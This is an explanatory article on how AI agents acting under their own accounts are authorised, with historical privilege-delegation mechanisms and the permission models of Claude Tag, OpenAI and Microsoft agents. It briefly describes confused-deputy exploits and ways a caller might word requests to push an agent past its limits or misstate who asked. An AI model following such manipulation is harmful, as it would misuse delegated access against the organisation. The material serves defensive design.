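# AI agents that act under their own permissions: access, oversight and responsibility when any employee can start one

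## What does it mean for an agent to act under its own permissions?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and taking its own steps with software tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Before a company uses an agent, someone has to decide which files, databases and payment systems it may access. If the agent serves one person, the easiest option is to let it use that person's access. Some organisations now give the agent its own accounts and permissions instead, which stay the same whoever uses it. A junior employee can then have the agent do work that the company would not allow that employee to do directly.

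*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a fairly simple loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a database query or a command that sends email. It writes a request to use one of them, a surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. Harness (2026), a company that sells tools for releasing software, contrasts this with older automation, in which a programmer wrote a step such as "create an issue in this project", colleagues reviewed it, and anyone could read in advance what it would do. Nobody can review an agent's action that way, because the model chooses it while the agent is running.

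The caller is the person whose request starts the agent or steers it while it works. An agent in a shared chat channel may have several callers at once, and one that starts on a schedule may have no caller.

### Accounts, grants and least privilege

Before a shared computer system opens a file for someone, it checks who is asking (authentication, often by password) and then whether that person may open the file (authorisation). Authorisation depends on grants, which are recorded permissions to do a particular thing to a particular resource, such as read the sales figures or delete a support ticket. Reading and deleting need separate grants because, as Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* points out, an application that only needs to read a person's profile should not be able to delete that person's files.

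Permissions are granted to an account, which need not belong to a person. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls whatever entity receives the permissions a "principal" and defines it as "the unit of accountability" in a computer system. That definition fits an employee, who both holds permissions and answers for using them, better than it fits a program, which can hold permissions but can't be disciplined or sued.

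A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that an application ordinarily logs in as the service account and can then access whatever that account can. A job that copies a database every night needs one because nobody is there to enter a password. An agent acts under its own permissions when it works through accounts like these, with permissions that an administrator granted to the agent itself.

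A single permission can allow a wider range of actions when an agent holds it. Surapani and colleagues note that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, while an agent turns goals into actions as it goes, and the results of one step, including material from untrustworthy sources, influence the next. A nightly copying job with permission to read customer records reads them in the same order every night, but an agent with the same permission may read any record at any hour, depending on the latest request.

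The usual defence is *least privilege*, which the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines as restricting each user or program to the minimum access that its assigned tasks require. That minimum is hard to determine for an agent because the same task can require different permissions depending on how the agent does it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records itself or send them to an outside service, which discloses them to another party.

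### Starting an agent, configuring it, and holding its powers

Saying that an employee "has access to" an agent doesn't specify which right the employee has. The right to invoke an agent is permission to start it, while the right to configure it is permission to change its instructions, tools and settings. Neither right permits the employee to do what the agent does, which requires the relevant grants in the employee's own name.

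Cloud providers already separate what an ordinary program may do from who may control it. In Google Cloud, a service account has its own permissions, and other people can have permissions over the account. The account might have permission to read the files in a storage area, while an engineer might have permission to attach the account to a machine, or to edit, disable or delete it. Customers of Lambda, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, likewise record who may invoke a program separately from what the program may do when it runs.

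Google Cloud also offers a much stronger permission than the right to invoke an agent. It lets a person log in as the agent's service account and reach everything the account can reach, without going through the agent. Someone who holds only the right to invoke can send the agent a request and wait for the outcome.

The right to configure an agent needs as much protection as the agent's own permissions. An employee who can rewrite an agent's instructions can use it for anything its permissions allow, and one who can connect it to other systems can expand its access. Harness therefore has separate permissions for writing an agent, publishing it for others, running it, and connecting it to a sensitive outside service. Zhou and Zhang report a finer division in SAGA, a research system, where permission to contact an agent does not determine whether the agent may act on the request. So an organisation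 could let someone start an agent for some purposes but not others.

### Three rules for what a running agent may do

What a running agent may do depends on the set of grants held by its caller (C), the set held by the agent itself (A), or both. With inherited permissions, the agent may do whatever the caller may do (C). With own permissions, it may do whatever its own grants allow (A), regardless of the caller's grants. Under the intersection rule, it may do only what both sets allow (A ∩ C).

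Suppose a company has a junior analyst who may read sales figures and support tickets. It also has an agent that may read sales figures, read customer records and issue refunds. The analyst has the right to invoke the agent and no right to configure it. So:

C = {read sales figures, read support tickets}

A = {read sales figures, read customer records, issue refunds}

| Rule | Formula | What the agent may do when the analyst calls it |
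|---|---|---|
| Inherited permissions | C | Read sales figures, read support tickets |
| Own permissions | A | Read sales figures, read customer records, issue refunds |
| Intersection rule | A ∩ C | Read sales figures |

The analyst can use the agent to set off something they could not do alone only if it acts under its own permissions. This holds beyond the example, because a caller gains only what the agent may do and the caller may not. The caller gains nothing if the agent inherits the caller's permissions (C) or is limited to those that both hold (A ∩ C), because the caller already has all of them. If the agent acts under its own permissions (A), the caller gains whatever is in A but not in C, which here is customer records and refunds.

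An agent with its own permissions may also lack access that its user has. If the analyst has access to support tickets but the agent doesn't, the analyst's request for a summary of this week's tickets will fail.

If the caller is instead the head of support, who holds all four grants, inheritance allows the agent all four. Own permissions still allow three, and intersection now allows the same three. Own permissions and intersection give different results only when the agent holds a grant that the caller lacks. An administrator can remove that difference without changing the rule by cutting the agent's grants down to what its least privileged caller may do. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) mentions this option for an agent in shared chat channels. With the analyst in the channel, the refund agent would keep only its access to the sales figures and could no longer issue refunds.

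All three rules exist in working software. *Identity and permissions*, from the data-catalogue company Alation, describes inheritance, where two users with different roles get different results from the same agent. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* describes the intersection rule, under which an application acting for a signed-in user can never have more privileges than that user. Even if the application has permission to update every profile in a company, an ordinary employee who runs it cannot update a colleague's. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* has the plainest statement of the own-permissions rule, saying that what the agent can do in a shared channel "never changes based on who asked".

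Harness also uses intersection and describes the result as the smaller of the two sets of permissions. That is true when one set lies inside the other. In the analyst's case, neither set lies inside the other, so the intersection is smaller than both.

### Why an organisation might let the agent do more than its caller

The main reason to give an agent its own permissions applies equally to automation without AI. An organisation may want to restrict what a user can do to a resource but still let that user run a task that needs more access. AWS's *Setting up Automation* gives this reason for scripted maintenance work. AWS's *Run an automated operation powered by Systems Manager Automation* gives the example of a routine that restarts servers, which a user can run without having any access to the servers.

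The refund case works the same way. If the company gave the analyst a grant to issue refunds, the analyst could use the payment system directly, for any customer the grant covered. If the agent holds the grant instead, and the company has set it up to refund only duplicate charges below some limit, the analyst can get those charges refunded without having a general power to issue refunds. But the comparison holds only as far as the agent applies those restrictions reliably. Unlike the server routine, which runs steps written in advance, the agent decides what counts as a duplicate charge while the analyst is talking to it in ordinary language.

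Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it sells an agent of this kind, offers two further reasons for an agent to have its own permissions. First, agents now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off, so their access can't depend on that person's presence. Second, several people may direct one agent. When three engineers and a product manager debug a fault together in one channel, it isn't obvious whose permissions the agent should inherit. Their employer could limit the agent to the permissions all four share, but then a newcomer with few permissions who joined the conversation would reduce what the agent could do for everyone.

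These two reasons count more against inheritance than against checking the caller's permissions. An agent can have its own accounts and keep working overnight while the system still compares each request with the grants of the person who made it. Anthropic plans an optional layer that would let the agent act only when both the channel's grants and the requesting user's grants allow it. Choosing between own permissions and intersection therefore requires a separate argument.

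### Acting in whose name

What an agent may do is one matter, and whose name other systems see when it acts is another. Impersonation means acting so that other systems see only the person and not the agent. Delegation means acting for a person in a way that keeps both the person and the agent visible. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard that defines both terms, add that neither applies when a program acts purely on its own behalf. (Google Cloud uses "impersonation" for something else: logging in as a service account, whether the one who does so is a person or another program.)

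The rules for what an agent can do don't determine whose name its actions are recorded under. An agent under the intersection rule can impersonate its caller, as Harness's agent does when it leaves a record in the name of the person who started the run, or it can act by delegation. An agent with its own permissions normally acts under its own account, so the refund will appear under the agent's name in the payment system's log. Whether the analyst's name also appears there depends on how the company has set up its systems.

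The analyst has no permission to issue refunds, but if the right wording can get the refund agent to issue any refund the analyst likes, withholding that permission protects very little. An agent with its own account does leave a trail that investigators can find. However, the Cloud Security Alliance observes that a separate identity identifies who acted but not who authorised the action or on whose behalf.

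In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns that teams often fail to establish whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or some mixture, and that the answer determines who is accountable when something goes wrong. Even when the identity is clear, several parties could be responsible. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the company can look to the analyst who made the request, the owner who handles the agent's technical operation, or the sponsor, the person or group answerable for the agent's purpose and for whether it should keep its access. The customer may look to the company itself, as the agent's deployer.

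## How did earlier systems let people run programs more powerful than themselves?

People have run programs with more access than their own since the early 1970s. Unix, an operating system from Bell Laboratories, included a general way to do this, and Dennis Ritchie, one of its two creators, applied for a patent on the method in 1973. Databases, company servers and cloud platforms have since adopted versions of it. All these systems depend on someone deciding in advance what the program will do, so they are an uncertain guide to AI agents.

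### Setuid and the password file

A Unix file has settings for who may read it, change it or run it as a program. These settings apply to the whole file, which is sometimes too crude. Ritchie's patent *Protection of Data File Contents* (1979) gives the example of a file that records how much computer time each user has used. Users should be able to look up their own usage but nobody else's. With permission to read the file, they could see everyone's figures, and without it they couldn't see their own.

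Ritchie's solution was a setting on program files called set-user-ID, or setuid. A program with this setting runs with the access of the program file's owner, whoever starts it. The owner of the accounting file can then write a program that finds the record of the person running it and prints only that record. The computer keeps two identity numbers for a running program. The effective user ID determines which files the program can open, and setuid changes it to the program file owner's ID. The real user ID remains that of the person who started the program, so the program can check who that is.

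The best-known use is changing a password. Unix systems commonly store passwords in scrambled form in a file called /etc/shadow. QNX's *Account database* lists it as a file that only root, the all-powerful administrator's account, can read or write. An ordinary user changes an entry in it by running a program called passwd, which root owns and which has setuid on. The Linux manual page, *passwd(1)*, describes most of the steps:

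1. The operating system starts passwd with root's access and keeps the user's own number as the real user ID.
2. If an ordinary user has named someone else's account, passwd refuses.
3. It prompts for the current password, scrambles the answer and compares it with the stored value. The user gets one attempt.
4. It checks whether the rules on password age allow a change yet.
5. It prompts twice for a new password, and rejects it if the two entries differ or the password is too simple.
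6. It writes the new value into that user's entry and exits, and root's access ends with it.

While it runs, passwd has enough access to change every password on the machine, including root's. Only the program's own code, not the operating system, limits it to one entry. This is an early form of the own-permissions rule, in which the program's permissions cover the whole file and the caller can use a tiny part of them after passing several checks.

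Some of those checks can concern the caller's own permissions. Ritchie and Thompson's *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* gives the example of the command that creates a directory, which also needs root's access. The command first checks whether the caller is authorised to create a directory in that place. So a program can hold its own permissions and still refuse requests that exceed the caller's, if its author wrote it to do so.

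Ritchie and Thompson call such programs "carefully written commands", and early Unix showed what happened without the care. Ritchie (1977), in *On the Security of UNIX*, describes an old version of the mail program that ran as root so that it could deliver messages into directories closed to other users. It added each message to a file named .mail. A user could create a link with that name that led to the password file, and then mail it a line defining a new account with root's powers. The program added the line, and the user logged in as root. Nobody had to break into the program or alter it, since it delivered text to the place the user named, using access that the user lacked. (Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler with a similar weakness gave such programs the name "confused deputy".)

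Ritchie also warns that if other users can overwrite a setuid program file, one of them can copy a different program onto it, and that program will run with the owner's access.

Even the password program took a long time to get right. Changing a password can involve copying the password file to a temporary location and back, and Bellovin (2005) warns in a university lecture of attacks timed to fall between the two steps. His remedy is to put the temporary copy in the protected system directory instead of the shared temporary directory. About thirty years after Ritchie's patent application, Sun's *Security Vulnerability Involving the passwd(1) Command* (2004) reported a flaw that might have let an ordinary user gain root's powers on two versions of the company's Unix system. These problems suggest that setuid is only as safe as the particular program that uses it, and that even a short program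 with one narrow job and few inputs is hard to make safe.

### Procedures that run with their author's rights

Databases have the same arrangement on a smaller scale. A stored procedure is a program kept inside a database, which users run by name. Oracle's *Managing Security for Definer's Rights and Invoker's Rights* describes two ways to decide what a procedure can access. A definer's rights procedure runs with the privileges of the user who owns it, like an agent with its own permissions. An invoker's rights procedure runs with the privileges of the user who calls it, like an agent with inherited permissions.

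A company could replace its refund agent with a definer's rights procedure named refund_duplicate, which takes a charge number as its only input. The procedure looks up the charge, checks that the same customer paid the same amount twice on the same day and that the amount is under $50, and then records a refund. The procedure's owner needs permission to write to the refunds table. The junior analyst needs only the EXECUTE privilege, which is permission to run the procedure, and has no other way to reach the table. If the company later revokes the owner's permission on the table, the procedure stops working for everyone.

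With invoker's rights, the same procedure would fail when the analyst ran it, because the analyst can't write to the table.

Definer's rights is the default, but Oracle's *Invoker's Rights and Definer's Rights (AUTHID Property)* says that this is for backward compatibility and calls invoker's rights "the preferred usage". Oracle especially recommends invoker's rights for procedures that belong to a highly privileged account, because an ordinary user who runs one then gains no extra privileges. For definer's rights procedures, it recommends a separate account with very few privileges, so that a mistake in the procedure exposes little. The company should therefore create an account that can only read charges and record refunds, and have that account own refund_duplicate instead of its chief database administrator.

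Invoker's rights create the opposite danger, that a program's author can misuse the privileges of whoever runs it. In Oracle's example, a junior programmer writes a procedure for checking syntax, and a manager with much greater privileges runs it. The procedure has the manager's privileges while it runs, so if the programmer has rewritten it to give themselves a pay rise, the database will make the change. Oracle therefore lets users control whose procedures may use their privileges, though by default everyone's may. An agent with inherited permissions creates the same danger. When the head of support runs an agent that a junior colleague configured, it follows the colleague's instructions with the head's access.

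### Clark and Wilson's rules for trusted programs

Setuid and definer's rights supply a mechanism but don't settle who should be allowed to write these programs or who should check them. In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published a model that answers both questions. Military computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that nobody can corrupt the accounts by fraud or mistake. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

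In their model, users never change important data directly. They can do so only by running an approved program, and the system keeps a list of permitted combinations, each consisting of a user, a program and the data that the user may change with that program. One entry might be:

(junior analyst, refund_duplicate, {charges, refunds})

Each entry in the list has to name a user, a program and the data that user may change with it. Suppose two clerks use the same posting program, but one may post only to the London ledger and the other only to the Paris ledger. If the system kept only a list of who may run the program and a separate list of which ledgers the program may change, both clerks could post to both ledgers.

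A program gets onto the list only after someone certifies that if the data are valid when it starts, they will be valid when it ends. "Valid" has a definite meaning that depends on the business, such as that the books balance. The program must also make either a valid change or no change for every possible value of unchecked input, which includes anything a user types. The old mail program would have failed this test, because a user could corrupt the password file by choosing a suitable destination and message.

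The model also requires that whoever certifies a program must not have the right to run it. Someone who could do both could approve a program that pays their own invoices and then use it. Separating the roles means that this fraud takes two people. Clark and Wilson applied the same reasoning to ordinary business processes, in which different people order goods, confirm their arrival and authorise payment. The computer can enforce the list of combinations, but people have to certify the programs, so the model's guarantee is only as reliable as their checking.

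### Administrators without administrator rights

Just Enough Administration (JEA), a feature of Microsoft's PowerShell command language for managing computers, applies this idea to the staff who maintain a company's servers. Microsoft gives the example of staff who manage DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses. DNS often runs on the machine that also controls the company's user accounts. To fix DNS problems, these staff need administrator rights on that machine, which effectively give them control of every account in the company.

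Under Microsoft's Just Enough Administration (JEA), staff log in with ordinary accounts, and a temporary "virtual account" carries out their commands. According to *Swimming in the Deep End*, by the security firm VerSprite, this account is by default one of the machine's administrators and has full rights there. A list of permitted commands limits what staff can do. JEA refuses anything the list doesn't explicitly allow, according to Microsoft's *Define role capabilities for a JEA endpoint*. The list can also restrict the values used with a command. In an example from Microsoft's guide *JEA Role Capabilities*, a user may restart a service only if its name is "Dns" or "Spooler" (the service that manages printing).

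Much of the guide is about commands that look harmless but would let users get around the restrictions. A company might allow a program called net.exe because staff use it to list shared folders, but the same program can also add a user to the administrators' group. Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. If one role allows the command that deletes items and another gives access to the file system, a user with both may be able to delete any file on the machine. The guide warns people who write custom functions not to pass a user's input to a command that executes whatever text it receives. It also says only highly trusted administrators should be able to edit the lists of allowed commands, because anyone who can edit them can add any command they want.

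Cloud platforms do something similar for creating resources. AWS Service Catalog offers staff a menu of approved products, such as a database server set up to company standards. AWS's *Create a launch constraint* explains that users ordinarily need their own permissions for every service a product involves. An administrator can avoid this by assigning the product a launch role. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or service can take on temporarily. AWS's *Amazon Service Catalog Launch Constraints* says that Service Catalog takes on the launch role whenever someone launches, updates or terminates the product. A developer can therefore obtain an approved database server without permission to create database servers in general. The launch role may have far broader permissions than that, since AWS requires it to have full access to CloudFormation for products built with CloudFormation,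 the AWS service that creates resources from a template.

### Why attaching an identity needs its own permission

Letting people choose which role a product or program uses can give them access they weren't granted themselves. Suppose an engineer may start virtual machines and install software on them, but has no access to payroll. If the engineer could attach any role in the company to a new machine, they could choose the role that reads payroll, log in to the machine and copy the data. Permission to start a machine would then give the engineer the permissions of every role that could be attached.

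AWS prevents this with a permission called iam:PassRole. To start a machine with a role attached, an engineer needs permission both to start machines and to pass that role. Administrators can limit the second permission to particular roles. An answer on AWS's user forum, *Restricting IAM CreateRole to disallow trust policies with external AWS accounts*, quotes an example from the company's documentation in which a user may pass only roles from an approved set. Google Cloud requires an equivalent permission, iam.serviceAccounts.actAs, to attach a service account to a machine. Someone who chooses both the account and the software can in effect act as that account.

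Running a program that already has an identity requires less permission than giving it one. On AWS's Lambda service, an engineer who creates a program must have permission to pass it a role, but a colleague who only invokes the program doesn't need that permission. The colleague can't change the code, and so can't use the role for anything else. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for agents, with a separate permission for publishing one that has shared connections.

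### What changes when the program is an agent

With each of these systems, an organisation can predict fairly well what a caller will be able to do, because the code is fixed, the caller supplies a few values that the code can check, and someone other than the caller has reviewed the program. An agent only partly meets these conditions.

A reviewer can read refund_duplicate and see that it never refunds $50 or more, however many times people run it. The refund agent's instructions may state the same limit, but the model processes them together with the caller's message, so reading the instructions doesn't show what it will do with a message nobody has tried. The company can send the agent a thousand test requests and count the improper refunds, but this only gives a failure rate for similar requests, and a caller who wants an improper refund will look for different ones. Clark and Wilson's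 rule about unchecked input requires a valid result, or no change, for every possible input, and no finite number of tests can show that.

An agent's inputs are also harder to check. JEA can compare a service name with a list of two, but an agent accepts any sentence, and whether "refund the second charge" is proper may depend on facts that aren't in the sentence. Microsoft's guide warns about commands that execute whatever text they receive, which nearly describes an agent, since its purpose is to turn a person's words into commands. Unlike such a command, a model can refuse a request, but it decides whether to refuse while running, so a reviewer can't certify that choice in advance any more than the model's other choices.

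Review of the author's work carries over better to agents. An organisation can require someone other than the author to approve an agent's instructions and tools, and it can require a separate permission to attach powerful accounts to an agent, as AWS and Google Cloud do for machines. But the distinction between writing a program and running it is weaker for agents. A caller on Lambda supplies data to code that someone else wrote, while an agent's caller partly determines the steps the agent takes. In the older systems, the author determined those steps and reviewers examined them. The right to invoke an agent therefore gives a caller more power than the right to invoke a Lambda program, though less than the right to rewrite one.

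Agents can also lack the reliable record of the caller that setuid had from the beginning. The passwd program can confine users to their own accounts because the operating system identifies who started it. When an agent uses its own account in the payment system, that system may receive only the agent's identity. If the model includes the caller's name in its request, a caller might get it to give a different name. A check on the caller is reliable only if the software around the model passes on the caller's identity by a route the model can't alter.

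### Keeping the fixed program underneath

An organisation can recover much of the older protection by keeping the fixed program and letting the agent call it. The refund agent would then have permission to run refund_duplicate but not to write to the refunds table, and the $50 limit would apply whatever the caller said or the model output. A persuasive caller could at worst obtain refunds that meet the program's conditions.

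Clark and Wilson's model supports this design. If every certified program leaves valid data valid, then so does any sequence of them, because each program starts with the valid data the previous one left. This holds whoever chooses the order, so an agent that can change data only through certified programs can't make valid data invalid, even if its choice of steps is unpredictable or foolish.

That guarantee concerns integrity, and an agent can do harm without violating it. It could read a customer's record with one approved program and email it to a stranger with another, while every item in the database remained valid. JEA's example of two roles that are dangerous together shows the same problem on a small scale, and an agent with dozens of tools allows many more combinations than anyone is likely to review. An agent can also defeat the separation of duties if the company lets it order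 goods, confirm their arrival and authorise payment through one account. The three people who used to do these jobs would no longer check one another, even though each step may be valid.

Limiting an agent to prewritten procedures also makes it less useful, because someone has to foresee each task and write a procedure for it. That is practical for refunds and password changes, but much less so for finding an unfamiliar fault in a company's software, where the engineers want an agent because they don't know in advance which steps the work will take. For such work, the agent needs broader permissions, and the organisation has to rely more on the model's choices.

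## How do today's agent products decide whose permissions apply?

Several companies now sell agents for this kind of open-ended work, and they differ on whose permissions the agent should use. Even a single product may use different permissions for the same request, depending on where the employee types it. The descriptions below are based on the makers' own documents from April to December 2026, and cover how the products are intended to work. Some details changed during those months.

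### One request through Claude Tag

Claude Tag brings Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into Slack, a workplace chat service. A company's Slack has one or more workspaces, each divided into channels, and replies to a message form a thread beneath it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced the product for business customers on 23 June, and it was still in public beta in early December. The details here are as of early December unless otherwise dated.

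Claude has its own accounts for work in channels. It posts in Slack as the Claude app. On GitHub, where programmers store and review code, it submits code as the Claude GitHub App. In every other connected system, it uses a service account that an administrator set up.

Suppose an employee asks for a chart of last week's signups, which is one of Anthropic's own examples. The figures are in the company's data warehouse, a database for analysis. The request goes through these steps:

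1. The employee tags Claude in a channel and describes the task. This starts a session in a thread under the message.
2. Anthropic's servers create a sandbox for the thread, an isolated environment in which Claude can read files and run code. The sandbox holds none of the keys to the company's systems.
3. Claude sends a query from the sandbox towards the warehouse. The query has to pass through Agent Proxy, a gateway between the sandbox and everything outside it.
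4. Agent Proxy compares the destination with rules that an administrator has set. If a rule matches, it takes the right credential (the key that identifies Claude's warehouse account) from a separate store and attaches it to the query.
5. The warehouse checks what Claude's account may read and returns the figures.
6. Claude draws the chart and posts it in the thread under its own name.

A colleague who has never had a warehouse account would get the same chart in that channel.

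The model never has the key, so a caller can't get the model to reveal it. The model could still misuse the access, because Agent Proxy attaches the key to any query that matches a rule, regardless of why the model sent it.

Administrators can also let Claude reach a website without a credential, and a new set-up allows a list of sites that software developers commonly need. Agent Proxy blocks other destinations, and Claude names the blocked address in the thread so that an administrator can add it. Web searches instead run on Anthropic's servers, and requests to GitHub go through a separate proxy.

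Anthropic lets administrators set proxy rules that limit a credential to certain addresses within a service and certain types of request, such as reading but not deleting. These rules control which functions Claude can call but not which records it gets back. The records depend on the permissions of Claude's account in the service, so to keep Claude out of some pages of the company wiki, an administrator has to restrict its account in the wiki itself.

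Anyone in a channel can steer a task Claude is running by replying in the thread, even if someone else started the task. In an example from Anthropic, Jordan asks Claude what remains to be done before a product launch. Sam then replies in the thread, telling Claude to include quotes from vendors, and Claude adds them without Sam having to tag it.

### Access by workspace and channel

Claude's permissions depend on the channel. An administrator can give Claude access across the company's whole Slack, in one workspace or in one channel. Anthropic calls these levels scopes. In any channel, Claude's access combines what administrators have granted for the whole Slack, for that workspace and for the channel itself.

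Suppose a company lets Claude read sales figures everywhere, read customer records in its support workspace, and issue refunds only in a private channel called #refunds. An employee who can have Claude issue a refund in #refunds can't do so in another support channel, where Claude can read the customer's record but has no account in the payment system.

The levels add together unless two of them have a credential for the same service. Claude then uses the credential from the narrower level and doesn't try the other one if the service rejects the request. A company can use this to reduce access in one place. For example, if Claude's usual warehouse key allows changes, a read-only key set for a busy public channel will replace it there.

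This arrangement makes Slack membership a form of access control. In most workspaces, anyone can join a public channel and use whatever access Claude has there. Anthropic advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels. An owner, the most senior kind of administrator, can also give Claude a set of tools in every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as names that begin with "inc-" for incidents. Anyone who can rename a channel can then give Claude those tools there by changing the name to fit. People who rename channels or invite colleagues to them may not realise that they are also deciding who can use tools such as the payment system.

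When an administrator adds the first credential for a service from the main list of connectors, it works by default in every workspace and channel as soon as they save it, which is easy to overlook. To limit it from the start, they have to add it from the page for a particular channel or workspace, or put it in a "bundle", a named set of tools that works only where someone has applied it.

Anthropic protects Claude's credentials much more closely than its instructions. Owners and administrators with a special role decide where credentials apply, and on the Enterprise plan they can let a "channel manager" add credentials for a particular channel. But by default, any channel member who also belongs to the company's Claude organisation can edit the standing instructions that Claude reads there, though an administrator can block this.

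Anthropic calls those instructions "guidance, not an enforced guardrail" and tells companies not to rely on them to prevent actions. A caller might also be able to delete a $50 refund limit written there, so the limit is better kept in a fixed program such as refund_duplicate.

### Who may invoke Claude

By default, anyone in a channel where Claude is present can give it work. According to Anthropic, they don't need a Claude account, because the organisation pays for the work. Claude may also respond to a message that doesn't tag it, so an employee can start work without meaning to.

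Anthropic's Team plan has a setting that generally limits Claude in Slack to people with an account in the company's Claude organisation. Enterprise customers can limit it to employees with certain roles. Both settings apply across the whole of Slack, and no setting limits Claude to a list of people in one channel. If only three of the fifty people in a support channel should be able to get refunds through Claude, the company has to put the payment account in a private channel for those three.

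An employee who isn't allowed to invoke Claude may still influence it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* described a system that withheld from Claude the text of such an employee's replies in a colleague's thread. By December, Claude could read those replies, labeled as coming from someone who can't use it. The replies may contain useful facts, but the restriction now depends partly on the model treating them as information rather than as requests.

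Anthropic also let more people use Claude during those months. In July, Claude didn't work in channels that a company shares with another company, and administrators couldn't change that. By December, it was still off there by default, but administrators could turn it on. Claude then answers the other company's staff and can use the tools attached directly to that channel on their behalf. It generally can't use the wider workspace's access there, but if a company attached its payment account to the channel itself, people it doesn't employ could have Claude issue refunds.

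### Direct messages and personal accounts

A one-to-one message to Claude, by contrast, normally runs on the user's own Claude account and uses the services that the user has connected to it. Anthropic says these connections inherit each person's permissions. Even here, Claude submits code as the Claude GitHub App rather than under the user's name, although it can reach only the repositories connected to the user's account.

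In some private conversations, Claude works through its own accounts instead of using the person's permissions. It does this in group messages, with the access an administrator has set for the workspace and for Slack as a whole. It also does this for employees without a Claude account, who can message it for up to seven days at the company's expense. They get the access Claude would have in a channel they created in the same workspace.

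In July 2026, Claude could use personal connections only in one-to-one messages. By December it could use them in channels as well, for the person they belong to. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks in a channel for a free half-hour on their calendar:

1. Claude shows a prompt that only this person can see, asking whether it may use their connections.
2. They allow it and choose to review the result.
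3. Claude reads the calendar with their permissions and shows them the free slot.
4. They approve it, and Claude posts it in the thread.

If a teammate asks the same question, Claude offers to use that teammate's own calendar. Other people in the thread can't use the first person's connections through their messages, and Anthropic designed Claude to treat those messages as information while it works on the task.

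The channel's ordinary access remains available during the task, so Claude can combine two sets of permissions. Take the junior analyst from the earlier example, and suppose that the analyst has connected both the sales system and the support tickets to a personal Claude account:

| Where the analyst asks | Permissions | What Claude may do |
|---|---|---|
| A channel with the refund agent's access | A | Read sales figures, read customer records, issue refunds |
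| A one-to-one message | C | Read sales figures, read support tickets |
| The same channel, with personal connections allowed | A ∪ C | Read sales figures, read customer records, issue refunds, read support tickets |

The symbol ∪ means everything in either set. Combining the sets lets Claude find a complaint in the tickets and refund the charge it concerns. It also allows more than inheritance, own permissions or intersection would, and it brings material that only the analyst is allowed to see into a conversation that others can read. Users can ask to review every result before Claude posts it. If they don't, an automatic check holds back anything that looks sensitive, but Anthropic warns that the check isn't guaranteed to work and doesn't account for what the other people in the channel are allowed to see.

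### Claude Tag when nobody is asking

Claude can also do recurring tasks, such as posting a summary every morning. Anthropic calls these routines and specifies that they run with the channel's access, not their creator's. They can never use personal connections. An employee who schedules a task can use the same access through Claude as one who types a request, even while away.

According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, as it stood in July 2026, anyone in the channel can create, edit or disable a routine. A routine's permissions don't come from its creator, and it keeps running if the creator leaves the company, but it stops if someone removes the creator from the channel.

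### OpenAI's two kinds of connection

Employees can build OpenAI workspace agents for repeated tasks and share them with colleagues in ChatGPT or Slack. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, last updated around late October 2026, the builder chooses between two types of account for each application the agent uses. With an "end-user account", each person who runs the agent logs in to the application as themselves, so the agent inherits their permissions. With an "agent-owned account", everyone who runs the agent uses one shared connection without having to log in.

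The choice applies to each application separately, so one agent can use both. For example, a builder could have it read the calendar of whoever is asking and then file a ticket through a shared account.

In Slack, the builder has to use shared connections for every application because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (April 2026), Slack can't pause a run while the person who asked logs in. The overview extends this to other settings where the agent can't interact with a user during a run. Moving an agent from ChatGPT to Slack can therefore change whose permissions it uses, even if its instructions and tools stay the same. An employee who got only their own files from it in ChatGPT may get the shared account's files in Slack.

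Despite its name, an "agent-owned" connection may use the builder's own account. Suppose the head of support builds a refund agent and connects it to the payment system with a personal login. When an analyst asks for a refund, the agent uses the head of support's permissions, not the analyst's or any the company chose for the agent. OpenAI warns that people who run such an agent may be able to read data or take actions as its creator. It recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs, which is similar to Oracle's remedy for definer's rights procedures.

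OpenAI also lets administrators separately permit staff to run agents, build them, publish them in the company's directory, and publish ones that use shared or personal connections. A company could let everyone build agents but allow only a small group to publish any that let others use a connected account. Once an agent is working in Slack, only its owner can add or change its applications, although colleagues with editing rights can change its instructions.

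The builder can limit a shared connection, for example by allowing the agent to send email only to company addresses. The builder describes the limit in ordinary language, and the software turns it into a rule for the builder to check. As with Anthropic's proxy, the rule restricts what the agent can ask an application to do, but not what the application returns. OpenAI gives the example of a rule against searching email for the word "confidential", which wouldn't stop another search from returning a message that contains it. By default, the agent also needs approval before it changes anything in an application, but the builder can turn this off.

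### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft supplies accounts for agents as a general service, which companies can use with agents from Microsoft or other makers. The service is part of Entra, its system for managing the accounts and permissions of an organisation. As of June 2026, Microsoft described four kinds of record for agents:

- An *agent identity blueprint* is a template from which an agent can create one or more identities.
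- A *blueprint principal* represents the blueprint inside a particular organisation, so that an agent built elsewhere can have identities there.
- An *agent identity* is the account with which an agent logs in and to which administrators give permissions.
- An *agent user* is an optional second account, paired with an agent identity, which can have different permissions.

A new identity starts with limited permissions, some of which it inherits from the blueprint. It can get more through an "access package", a set of permissions the company has defined in advance. An administrator can assign one directly, or the agent's sponsor can request one. The agent can also request one itself, but it can't approve the request, which goes to approvers the company has chosen.

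An agent whose identity is separate from its user's may still share permissions with other agents. In Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity. If one of them is given access to customer records, the others get it too. An agent gets its own identity when someone publishes it.

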